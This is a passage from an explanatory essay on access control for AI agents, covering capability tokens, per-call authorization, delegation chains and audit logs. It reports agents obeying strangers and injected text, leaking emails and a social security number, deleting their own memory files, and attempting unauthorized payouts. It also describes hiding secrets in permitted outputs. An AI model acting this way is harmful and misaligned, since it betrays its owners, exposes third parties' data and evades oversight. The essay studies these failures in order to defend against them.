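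Mellafe Zuvic then demonstrated the consequence on a simulated merchant system, using a fixed tool call in place of a compromised model's output. The call was written to redirect the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain's default code carried it out. The same call failed when it first went through ScopeGate, a program Mellafe Zuvic wrote to check each request against the operator's approved tools, approved accounts and spending limits.

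ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorized requests from a model that adapted its attempts over 40 rounds. It also allowed all ten legitimate requests in the main test of false refusals, but ten is so few that the true rate of wrongful refusals could plausibly be as high as one in four. The same person wrote the program and the prepared attacks, which is another reason for caution. The demonstration of the missing check is more convincing because one counterexample is enough to establish it.

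Missing checks matter only if models make such requests. In a related test of 27 models, 12 cheaper ones attempted the unauthorized action in 60 percent of trials on average, compared with 19 percent for 15 flagship models. The wording of the injected text made a large difference. Mistral Large attempted the action in 3 percent of trials when the text was crude, but in 46 percent when it presented the action as a necessary part of the user's task. These figures are for sandboxed attempts in one researcher's set of single-turn scenarios, so they do not show how often deployed agents cause losses.

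Even a good check on values would not separate the agent's exploration from its acts on the organization's behalf. If the purchasing agent sends a trial payment of €9,400 to an approved supplier, the payment passes the check because the account is on the list and the amount is within the limit, and it is wrong only because nobody has decided to make it.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

In *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues observed confused deputies in a live laboratory. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, the program behind MJ Rathbun, and gave them email accounts, a shell and access to the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

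One researcher, who did not own the agent Ash, complained to it about a lost email, said time was running out and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, and later the text of nine emails unrelated to the researcher. This meets the formal condition for a confused deputy because Ash used its access to a mailbox that the researcher could not access. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give a non-owner a social security number contained in an email but disclosed the number when the person asked for the whole email.

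Agents also misidentified their owners. When a researcher adopted the display name of Ash's owner, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was different and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There, Ash accepted the impostor as its owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and let the impostor reassign administrative access.

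In another attack, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to store a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added instructions to it. Ash obeyed them about half the time at first, and eventually every time after the researcher reworded them. Ash removed people from the server and, without being told to, shared the link with another agent.

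The agents resisted some attacks, but not consistently. One rejected instructions hidden in encoded text and images, as well as fake system settings. Jarvis refused to alter stored emails directly, even when a researcher argued that the storage it shared with the mail server made the change acceptable. Doug and Mira both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but when the same researcher asked each to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied.

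Shapira and colleagues conclude that such agents lack a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom they serve and what they owe to everyone else. Their agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or coercively. The researchers also regard prompt injection as a structural feature of language models that developers can't simply fix, because instructions and data reach the model as the same kind of text.

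The study is good evidence that these failures can happen, but it was not designed to measure how often they do. Its setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which says that the agents are not meant to serve several users and that untrusted people should not be able to message them. Following that advice would have blocked many of the attacks. The purchasing agent can't shut out strangers so completely, though, because it has to read what suppliers send.

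### One process with both modes' access

If the firm runs its purchasing agent as a single process with both the copied ledger and the bank login, that process has access for two purposes, like Hardy's compiler. Nothing in a payment request indicates which purpose it serves. The bank checks the login, which is valid either way. Whether a trial run makes a real payment therefore depends on the model's judgment at each step, and anything the model reads can influence that judgment.

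In this sense, the way the process is built makes it a confused deputy. It may run for years without making a wrong payment, but nothing outside the model would stop one. The error can happen without an attacker, because an agent can mistake which mode it is in.

The firm could ask the agent to label each request "trial" or "real", much as Tymshare let its compiler switch between authorities. That worked because programmers had decided in advance which authority the compiler would use for each write. The agent would choose each label as it worked, using the same judgment that a forged invoice may already have misled. Mellafe Zuvic similarly argues that if a model can write or widen its own permissions, an injection that corrupts the request can corrupt the permissions too. The firm therefore has to set the mode outside the model, and a process in scratch mode must not have the bank login.

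A better-trained model would make fewer mistakes, and Surapani and colleagues accept training as a useful first filter, but they argue that it can't be the only one because it makes compliance more likely without guaranteeing it. They propose that an agent that has read untrusted material should, by default, lose the ability to make changes in the same session. At the firm, one process would read invoices and try out plans without the bank login, and another would make the payments. A forged account number could still reach the paying process inside a plan that the director has accepted, so someone would have to check the plan's contents as well as its origin.

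## Giving each mode its own access rights

To set the mode outside the model, the firm has to decide in advance what each process can access. In capability-based security, each process holds the unforgeable tokens Hardy called for and can use only the resources those tokens cover.

### Tokens that name and permit

The idea dates from the first computers that many people used at once. In *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), Dennis and Van Horn gave each computation a list of "capabilities", a term that Shapiro (2004), in *Thinking About Capabilities*, credits to them. Each capability points to an object, such as a block of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it, for example read it but not change it. A program refers to an object by its position on the list, so it can't refer to anything that isn't on it.

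Dennis and Van Horn also described something close to scratch mode. A programmer testing a new program expects faults and wants to protect everything else from them. Their design runs the new program in an "inferior sphere" with its own capability list. The superior program copies selected capabilities into that list, and can weaken them when copying them or delete them later. It can grant only capabilities it holds itself. If the program under test tries to use something that isn't on its list, the system suspends it and alerts the superior program.

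In 2003, Miller and colleagues argued that capability systems can keep access from spreading and can take it back, though many researchers believed such systems could do neither. In the systems Miller and colleagues defend, Alice can give Bob a token for Carol only if she already holds tokens for both of them. So if no chain of tokens connects a group of programs to the outside, its members can't create one, even by cooperating. To be able to take access back, Alice gives Bob a token for a forwarder, a small program that passes his requests to Carol, and keeps the switch that disconnects it. After she uses the switch, Bob still has his token, but it and any copies he gave to others no longer work.

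Under these rules, no customer could have made Hardy's compiler write to the billing file. Customers would have had to supply a token for the debugging output instead of a file name, and they had no token for the billing file. Even if the compiler had mixed up its tokens, the worst it could have done was write debugging output to the statistics file, because it had no token for the billing file either.

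### Two sets of tokens

Each mode can then have its own set of tokens. The purchasing agent's scratch process gets tokens to read and change the copied ledger and to run calculations. It gets no tokens that give it access to anything outside the workspace, even indirectly. The firm has to check what each program can do, because a token for a harmless-looking report generator would give the process such access if the generator could send email. The delegated process gets tokens to pay particular invoices.

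A trial payment in the scratch process can't reach the bank, regardless of which mode the agent believes it is in or what text a forged invoice contains. The separate tokens also limit the damage if the agent in the delegated process wrongly believes it is in a trial. It can't send an oversized transfer to see what happens, because its tokens cover only the invoices in the accepted plan.

The contents of the delegated set follow from an intersection:

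allowed actions = principal's rights ∩ agent's grant ∩ task's scope

*The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's access design from the internet company Cloudflare, applies this rule when a task starts, then removes any access the resource's owner forbids. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) similarly proposes giving an agent only the access that it requests and that both its grant and policy allow.

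Suppose the finance director may approve payments of up to €50,000 each, and the agent's standing grant covers approved invoices of up to €10,000 each. This week's plan lists nine approved invoices totaling €58,000, including one for €12,000 that the director overlooked.

| Payment | Director's rights | Agent's grant | This week's task | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €9,400 invoice in the plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
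| €12,000 invoice in the plan | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| €7,200 approved invoice, due next month | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| €30,000 deposit to a new supplier | Yes | No | No | No |

The agent can therefore pay eight invoices worth €46,000, but the ninth goes back to the director. Accepting a plan does not expand the agent's standing access rights.

Each hand-over may only narrow the access, which programmers call attenuation. The purchasing agent might pass three freight invoices, for €3,100, €4,400 and €5,000, to a sub-agent. The sub-agent's tokens cover only those three payments, totaling €12,500, expire after two hours, and don't let it pass access to another agent. If a forged email tricks the sub-agent into trying to pay a fourth invoice, the payment fails, even though the purchasing agent could have made it.

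Sub-agents can together exceed their parent's spending limit even if each one's grant is smaller than the parent's. The purchasing agent, with a grant of €46,000, could give five sub-agents €20,000 each, for a total of €100,000. Naming individual invoices doesn't fully solve this, because two sub-agents could hold tokens for the same invoice and pay it twice. The firm needs a single counter, kept where the payments go out, that deducts every payment from the original grant.

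The intersection also assumes that the agent acts for one principal at a time. Silverlock describes an agent that serves both Alice, who may read revenue data, and Bob, who may not. If the agent works only with what both may see, it becomes much less useful. If it uses Alice's data or reuses an answer it computed for her, it may reveal revenue data to Bob. According to Silverlock, no widely deployed system is known to solve this end to end.

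### A token for every call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, present a system that authorizes each tool call separately. When the model proposes a call, a policy engine, which is ordinary code and not a model, issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

1. The system has not locked the agent out for earlier misbehavior.
2. The policy's catalog includes the requested operation.
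3. Sensitive values, such as a payment's recipient, don't come solely from untrusted text.
4. The agent has declared a purpose that the policy permits for this operation.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds valid tokens for any steps that must come first, such as checking the balance.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination within the session.

In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money allows one transfer within 30 seconds. A separate gateway forwards the call only after checking the token's signature, expiry, remaining calls and revocation status, and confirming that the agent, action and resource match. An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session, but the action and resource must stay the same, the time and number of calls can't grow, and the number of further hand-overs must shrink. The gateway checks every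 link back to the original token. The published rule compares each delegated token with its parent but doesn't limit the total calls across all tokens delegated from the same parent.

Revocation depends on the trust score, which starts at 0.8. Each refused call or other anomaly multiplies it by 0.7, so three in a row bring it to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. By default, the agent loses its right to make changes after the second anomaly, and the system locks it out after the third. The sample policy also requires a score of at least 0.8 for a transfer. A single refusal would block new transfers until the agent had made about 79 ordinary calls, because each of those closes only 1 percent of the gap between the score and 1.

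That strictness suits delegated mode, but it would severely hamper an agent that explores by trial and error. The firm also still has to decide which process may request payment tokens, because the model itself supplies the declared purpose.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system with two OpenAI models on two sets of prompt injection attacks. AgentDojo has 949 attacks on agents that handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054.

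| Test and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Change in tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | −5.9 points |

Issuing a token took a median of 67 microseconds and verifying one took 80, so the checks add almost nothing to a model's response time. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o either required only a misleading text answer, which never passes through a tool, or exploited values and data fields that the policy left unprotected.

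These results are good evidence that checks outside the model can stop attacks that the model would have carried out, but weaker evidence about ordinary deployments. The researchers finalized the policies before running any tests, but they wrote them using the tests' tool and task descriptions. They also ran each condition only once. The attacks were fixed, whereas a real attacker could study the policy and look for an unprotected field.

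### Controlling what a delegate can pass on

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what happens after an agent hands over a task. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarize a confidential contract, and the agent passes the formatting to a worker. A clause planted in the contract instructs the reader to send all restrictive covenants to an outside web address. The worker might obey, give its own helper more access than it has itself, or keep working after the user has canceled the task.

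A DelegateGuard grant specifies who holds it, for what purpose, which labeled kinds of data the holder may carry, which operations it may perform, where the data may go and how many more times it may delegate. A trusted program called the adapter creates the first grant from the user's task. After that, a monitor outside the model permits an action only if all of these conditions hold:

- The agent that proposes the action holds the grant.
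- The action's purpose falls within the grant's purpose.
- The grant includes the operation, the data labels and the destination.
- Nobody has revoked this grant or any grant it derives from.

The formatting worker's grant lets it send output only in the reply to the user, so the monitor blocks it from sending to the outside address. The monitor also blocks the worker from creating a helper whose grant includes that address. Revoking a grant disables everything derived from it, which matters because a queued worker may start after the user has canceled the job. If the finance director cancels the payment plan, the sub-agent with the freight invoices loses its access when the purchasing agent does.

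The monitor blocked all 45 attacks in a scripted test and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. Tran-Truong and colleagues call this a conformance check, since any correct implementation would do the same. A more informative test gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, several turns to plan, run into refusals and try again. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without protection and in 9 of 45 with DelegateGuard. With DelegateGuard, the model also completed all 45 tasks that were not under attack. Each of the monitor's decisions took one or two microseconds.

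In another test of complete workflows, a plain list of permitted destinations leaked no more often than DelegateGuard. In ten further cases, a worker acted after cancellation or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the plain list allowed them all.

### A limit on monitors that ignore content

All nine remaining leaks came from code review tasks, in which the worker has to post a comment that outsiders can read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that a monitor cannot rule out such leaks if it decides by holder, purpose, data labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, and ignores the content and quantity of the data. For every destination that is both authorized and observable from outside, in some run the agent sends a secret there and the monitor permits it.

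The proof takes a harmless message that the monitor permits and replaces only its text with the secret. The monitor doesn't check the text, so it must permit the new message too, and anyone watching the destination can read the secret. More careful permissions of the same kind don't help, because the argument works for any destination they leave open.

In scratch mode, the firm can avoid this problem by authorizing only destinations that outsiders can't observe. When the researchers treated every legitimate destination as internal, DelegateGuard's leaks fell to zero. The firm can't do this in delegated mode, because the purpose of that mode is to act where outsiders can see the result. For example, if a bank transfer has a free-text reference line, the purchasing agent could pay the right supplier the right amount but put a customer's personal details in the reference.

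Delegated mode therefore also needs checks on content, but crude ones can block legitimate work. In the test of complete workflows, a monitor that blocked every message containing the secret stopped all leaks, but agents completed only 20 percent of the legitimate tasks, because most of those tasks also required sharing confidential material. Silverlock suggests limiting what the agent can write. In one example, a finance agent's report can contain only a status and some totals in a fixed format, with no free text. The firm could likewise have its payment software fill in the reference from the invoice number. This would leave the agent far less room to hide a secret, though it could still encode a little in the timing of its payments.

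### Fixing the program or fixing the policy

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, controls how an agent plans as well as what it can access. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted material such as invoices. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy at every tool call. Text in an invoice can therefore change a value but can't add a step to the program.

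That guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) constructed an example in which one agent copied untrusted database text into its request to another. The second agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction and emailed job applicants' details to an attacker. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent used CaMeL without the extension, and 0.0 percent with the extension.

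The protection makes agents less useful. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced agents' success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The extension reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defenses. Most failures happened because CaMeL requires the program before the agent sees any data, so the agent can't add a step when a result shows that it needs one. CaMeL is therefore a poor fit for exploration, but it suits paying for a plan that someone has already accepted.

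*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent plan as it goes and controls its permissions instead. A model writes a policy from the user's request, such as "Slack messages may go only to Alice", and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether each change only removes permissions. If so, the system applies it automatically; otherwise, it asks for approval. Injected text that fools the model therefore can't widen the agent's access without approval.

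In the current version, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on the ASB benchmark. These figures assume a careless user who approves every request. When a person reviewed each policy on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent and their own system, AgentCap, on the same AgentDojo tasks. Without attacks, GPT-4o completed 68 percent of the tasks with Progent and 78 percent with AgentCap. The comparison slightly favors AgentCap because people had written its policies in advance, while Progent's model had to write its own during the task.

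### Access that only shrinks

Progent lets an approver widen an agent's access during a task. Silverlock proposes a stricter rule, the Trust Ratchet, under which access removed during a task returns only in a newly authorized task.

Silverlock's example is a nightly agent that collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. Its ten-minute grant also lets it open support cases with the processor. The firm's policy classifies the report as protected, so before the agent receives it, the system closes the routes to the processor and its support desk and waits for every checkpoint to confirm the change. The agent then reads a ledger in which someone has planted an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The request fails, even though the original grant covered support cases.

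Nobody can reopen that route within the task, even by approving it. A new task has to start in a fresh isolated environment, and protected data brought into it stay restricted unless an authorized person lifts the restrictions. An agent can therefore move from delegated to scratch mode by losing tokens, but it can't return to delegated mode.

Starting a new process at each change of mode is a better rule than Progent's. If the director approved wider access for the process that planned the payments, every supplier's email, including any planted instructions, would still be in its context when it began paying. A new paying process can start with only the accepted plan. However, each change of mode causes a delay and loses some context. Silverlock offers the design as a reference architecture and reports no tests of it, so its effect on finished work is unknown.

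### Who writes the grants

Critics of fine-grained permissions have long objected that nobody can write them correctly, and the new systems provide some evidence for this. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one convenient outside address to DelegateGuard's first grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. When they left out one necessary operation, the monitor blocked all 45 legitimate actions. AgentCap's customer-service policy covers only eight operations, yet its first version contained contradictory conditions that would have kept any agent from getting permission to delete a customer.

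A program that checks policies before use found that contradiction, which partly answers the objection. Silverlock adds that a firm can write one template for each kind of task and reuse it for every run, so the work grows with the variety of tasks, not their number. Logs can then show which permissions go unused and which refusals keep interrupting legitimate work. A person should still decide on each change, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency. A few templates would probably be enough for paying invoices, but a general office assistant would need many more, and a model would probably have to draft them.

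Access rights are harder to set for open-ended work, because nobody knows at the start what it will require. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a colleague's to-do email. The agent learns that it must read other messages and post to Slack only after it opens the email. They propose widening access, with approval, as the task unfolds. On the AgentDojo benchmark, only 6 percent of policy changes needed approval. That is encouraging, but the benchmark's tasks are short and well defined. An agent that spends days on a vague assignment could ask far more often, and Silverlock warns that people who see a stream of mostly harmless requests soon approve them without reading.

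Keeping the two modes apart removes part of the difficulty. The firm limits where the purchasing agent can act, so it doesn't have to predict what the agent will try on the copied ledger. Once the director accepts a plan, the plan lists the payments that the delegated grant must cover. Separating the modes doesn't help when the agent can learn something only by dealing with outsiders. To find out what a steel merchant would charge for ten tonnes, the agent has to ask, and the merchant will take the question as coming from the firm. The firm could give the agent a separate grant to request quotes from ten named merchants, with no token for placing an order.

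## Carrying proof of delegation with each request

The steel merchant, the bank and the company that hosts the firm's code see only the requests that reach them over the internet, not the grants the firm has set up internally. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* that outside parties like these must be able to verify that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. When the purchasing agent requests a €9,400 transfer, the bank needs to know who is acting (the agent), for whom (the finance director, on the firm's behalf) and under which grant (payment of this week's approved invoices).

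Authentication establishes who the caller is. Authorization determines whether the caller may do what it asks. Delegation explains whose rights the caller is using.

### Appearing as the user or naming both

The firm can have the agent deal with the bank through impersonation or delegation, as Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define them in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. This specification, also known as RFC 8693, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Under impersonation, the agent receives some of the director's rights and the bank can't tell the two apart. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and each request names both of them, so the bank can see that the agent represents the director.

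*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, distinguishes delegation from sharing a credential with the example of a nightclub that gives each member a secret code. If you tell Alice your code, she can get in, but the club can't tell which of you came, and you can't shut her out without changing your code. Delegation requires that you can revoke Alice's access without changing your own, and that the club can tell which visits were hers.

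An agent with the director's bank password is in Alice's position. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also the easy one. It considers the problem harder for consumer services, because they have little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself.

### One delegated payment

OAuth is the standard that lets people allow an app to read their calendar without giving it their password. Token exchange extends it so that a program can trade tokens it already has for a new one suited to a particular service. An authorization server checks the old tokens and issues the new one. Suppose the firm runs such a server and the bank has agreed to trust it. To pay an invoice, the software around the purchasing agent sends the server these fields:

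| Field | Value in this example | What it tells the server |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | Token exchange | The kind of request |
| `audience` | The bank's payment service | Where the agent will use the new token |
| `scope` | `pay-invoices` | Which rights it wants |
| `subject_token` | A token identifying the director | On whose behalf it asks |
| `actor_token` | A token identifying the purchasing agent | Who will act |

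Two more fields give the types of the last two tokens. The director's token can also contain a `may_act` entry naming the purchasing agent as someone who may act for the director. The server can compare that name with the one in the actor token before it issues a token with contents like these:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "exp": 1796385000,
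  "scope": "pay-invoices",
  "sub": "finance-director@firm.example",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent@firm.example" }
}
```

The first line identifies the issuer, and the second identifies the service that should accept the token. The third is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 11:50 UTC on 4 December 2026. The lines after the scope identify the subject, on whose behalf the agent acts, and the actor, which is the agent. The server typically signs the token so that the bank can detect changes. The bank still has to know from its own records that the director can commit the firm's money.

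A request without an actor token can produce only impersonation, and the bank would see just the director's name. Even with an actor token, whether the new token names the agent depends on the server's policy, so a firm that wants delegation has to configure its server to require it.

A scope is a short label that can cover more than the agent needs. A single request for `read` and `pay` at both the accounting system and the bank covers all four combinations, even if the agent only needs to read the ledger and pay through the bank. The label `pay-invoices` also cannot specify a payee or a €10,000 limit. NIST points to an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows more detailed permissions, so the firm could request a token covering one payment of €9,400 to one merchant.

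Tokens can also be stolen, and anyone who obtains an ordinary "bearer" token can use it. NIST recommends narrowly scoped, short-lived tokens and a protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which makes the caller prove that it also holds a particular cryptographic key.

### Adding a sub-agent

The purchasing agent now hands the three freight invoices to a sub-agent. The sub-agent's software presents the payment token as the subject token and its own token as the actor token. If the server preserves the history, the new token's `act` entry contains another one:

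```
"act": {
  "sub": "freight-agent@firm.example",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent@firm.example" }
}
```

The outer entry identifies the current actor, and the inner one identifies the agent that passed the task on. This record can disappear in several ways:

- The purchasing agent gives the sub-agent its own token, so the bank sees only the purchasing agent.
- The sub-agent asks the purchasing agent to send the payment request for it, with the same result. Bucci and colleagues call this proxying.
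- The authorization server issues a token without the earlier history, which the specification allows.
- The request moves to a system that uses another kind of token. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an April draft, points out that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent delegated actors across three common token types.

Even with a complete chain, the bank can't check that access narrowed at every step, because the inner entries identify earlier actors but don't record what each one was entitled to pass on. The specification calls these earlier actors "informational only" and forbids the bank from considering them when it decides whether to allow a request. If the director revokes the purchasing agent's token after the exchange, the sub-agent's token may keep working until it expires, because the exchange doesn't link the two.

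Bucci and colleagues want a stricter scheme, where the service checks every delegation in the chain before it acts. Each party is then responsible to whoever delegated to them. If Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol, and Carol to Dave, and Dave misuses the access, Carol holds Dave responsible, Bob holds Carol responsible, and Alice holds Bob responsible. Alice doesn't need to know who Dave is. This would suit a supplier whose agents pass work to a subcontractor the firm has never heard of.

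Their draft also opposes bans on passing access further, which some systems for limiting agents rely on. It argues that a delegate who needs help will get around a ban by sharing a secret or proxying requests, either of which hides who acted. Alan Karp, the draft's editor, proposes that an ordinary program hold an AI agent's secrets and use them at the agent's request, so the agent would have none to share. The agent could still proxy requests unless all its communication with other agents and services went through that program.

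### Credentials designed for agents

South and colleagues propose three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another describes the agent, and the third, the delegation token, authorizes that agent to carry out limited tasks for that user. The director would log in to an identity provider, the service that confirms users' identities, register the purchasing agent there, and then issue the delegation token. A merchant could check the token with the same provider.

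The description of the agent can include its limitations. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with basic credentials and gets access to everything the doctor can see, including a specialist's video. The agent can process only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor may rely on that diagnosis. If the portal had received a description of this limitation, it could have requested that a human review the video.

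South and colleagues also suggest giving an assistant separate credentials for work and private life, so that services can reject actions that mix the two. The firm could likewise issue a delegation token to its paying process but not to its scratch process. South and colleagues don't test their design, so the paper offers no evidence of how often agents or users would get the permissions wrong.

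Bucci and colleagues doubt that an agent's identity is much use by itself. They compare it to a car's identification number. If someone hits your car from behind, you want to know who was driving. An agent that exists for a few seconds can't be the responsible party, and a malicious user can start another. This is a good argument against tokens that identify only the agent, but a weaker one against South and colleagues' proposal, which ties the agent to a verified user.

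That tie has a drawback for the user. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. A steel merchant that recognizes the firm's agent may notice that it checks the price every morning and conclude that the firm is desperate for steel. Jones and colleagues recommend putting only the necessary data in a token, and allow the user to appear under a pseudonym. A price request might need only the pseudonym, while a bank transfer has to identify the account holder.

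### Standards in late 2026

In its August analysis, NIST argues that organizations can build on standards they already have. It wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it. For agents inside a company, it recommends OAuth together with SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs their own identities so they don't have to use a person's.

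Newer IETF work aims to carry this information further. The Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) group is extending program identities across different systems. Transaction Tokens would carry the details of an authorization through a chain of calls and help ensure that access narrows along the way. Plain token exchange does not ensure this narrowing.

Much of this work is unfinished. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a series of meetings, beginning in September, at which the IETF's OAuth group examined whether its old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. The proposals vary in maturity, and discussing one does not make it a standard. At its later meeting in San Francisco, the IETF held a "Birds of a Feather" session on delegation and traceability for agents, a format it uses to explore topics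 that may not yet have a working group.

NIST's own project is at an early stage too. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, its February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and a demonstration is still only planned. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, was still inviting comments in November. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

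The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, received six refinements to its authorization rules in July. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* explains that one deployment may involve a user, a host application, several clients and servers, authorization servers, and the databases or outside services behind them. A firm can already name both the director and the agent in tokens for systems it controls, but it can't yet assume that every supplier's systems can interpret those tokens.

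### Writing the grant down

A payment token may last only minutes, and its scope is a label, so the firm also needs a lasting record of what the label covers and who supervises the agent. Duet's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* describes such a record proposed by the World Economic Forum, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). It lists in one place the agent's permitted actions, the contexts and conditions in which it may take them, and the oversight assigned to it.

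Each record covers one deployment, so the same agent can have different records for different workflows. The purchasing agent's record for payments could specify approved invoices, the €10,000 limit and the director as supervisor. ACAP is meant for production systems, but the firm could also write a second record for work on the copied ledger, with no permitted outside actions. The firm can widen or narrow a record as it learns how the agent behaves. When several agents work together, ACAP treats them as one system for authorization, so the firm still needs token chains or logs to find out which of them acted.

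An ACAP record is a document, and software has to enforce it. OpenClaw's *Delegate architecture* shows how an organization might set up an agent with an identity of its own. In OpenClaw's default "personal mode", the agent uses its owner's credentials and its replies come from the owner. A "delegate" has its own email address and calendar, and recipients see its name followed by "on behalf of" and the principal's name. The documentation describes three tiers:

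1. The delegate reads mail, calendars and files, and drafts messages for a person to send.
2. It sends messages and creates calendar events under its own name.
3. It works on a schedule under standing orders, and people review the results afterwards.

The first tier resembles scratch mode because nothing goes out without approval. But the delegate reads the organization's real mailbox with the organization's permission, so it is already using delegated authority.

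Some of the limits depend on the model's cooperation. Rules such as never emailing outsiders without approval go into text files that the model reads at the start of each session, and the documentation calls them "the last line of defense". Tool restrictions are stronger because OpenClaw enforces them outside the model. But the sample configuration blocks the tools for writing and editing files while still letting the agent run commands, which can write files too. Preventing this requires the sandbox that OpenClaw recommends for high-security deployments.

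The account settings need similar care. In Microsoft 365, an application with the general permission to read mail can open every mailbox in the organization until an administrator restricts it. Google's "domain-wide delegation" lets a service account impersonate any user in the organization, so it is impersonation rather than delegation in Jones and colleagues' terms. OpenClaw has the service account impersonate only the delegate's account, but anyone who stole a key with broad permissions could also impersonate the director.

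### Assigning an act to a mode afterwards

If a merchant asks about an order that nobody at the firm remembers, the firm has to find out whether it came from a trial or from delegated work. Bucci and colleagues explain that ordinary logs record who did what, to what, and when, but often omit who delegated which permission to whom. In their example, Alice gives Carol access to a file because Bob asked her to. The log shows that Alice granted access but not that Bob requested it. If Carol misuses the file and Alice doesn't know her, Alice has nobody to hold responsible.

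Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions want records clear enough to reconstruct events and to distinguish human intent from agent execution. For the purchasing agent, the program that starts each process could record its mode before the model runs. Every later entry would then include the process, the token it used and the grant behind that token. Starting from a payment or an order, an auditor could work back to the mode:

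| What the auditor finds | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| The paying process's token, and an item in the accepted plan | Delegated work within the grant |
| The paying process's token, and an item outside the plan | Delegated work that exceeded the agent's authority |
| A request from the scratch process | An effect that left the scratch workspace |
| The director's own login | The director, or any agent that has the password |

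The last row shows the practical drawback of impersonation. If the request didn't contain the distinction, no later analysis of the bank's records can recover it.

The log has to be stored where the agent can't change it. OpenClaw keeps session transcripts in local files and advises organizations to keep the email provider's audit logs as well. The provider's logs are better evidence, because an agent that can run commands may be able to delete its own transcripts, much as Ash deleted its memory files.

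A reliable log settles the matter inside the firm, but apparent authority can still bind the firm to a trial order.

### Wrong purposes and missing tokens

Even perfect records don't show that an act served the purpose for which authority was granted. Duet describes Mona, an AI agent that manages a café in Stockholm in an experiment by the startup Andon Labs. Mona ordered large quantities of supplies that didn't match the menu it had designed. Each order could have carried a valid token naming Mona, the café and a permission to buy supplies, and the supplier would have had no reason to refuse. Adding the purpose to the token wouldn't help much, because "supplies for the café" describes both useless and useful orders.

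A supplier can verify that a café's agent may place an order, but only the café knows whether the order suits its menu. Likewise, a code host can verify that an agent may change a program without knowing whether the change is the one an engineer asked for. So the organization has to check the proposed act against its purpose before issuing the token, or soon enough afterwards to correct a mistake.

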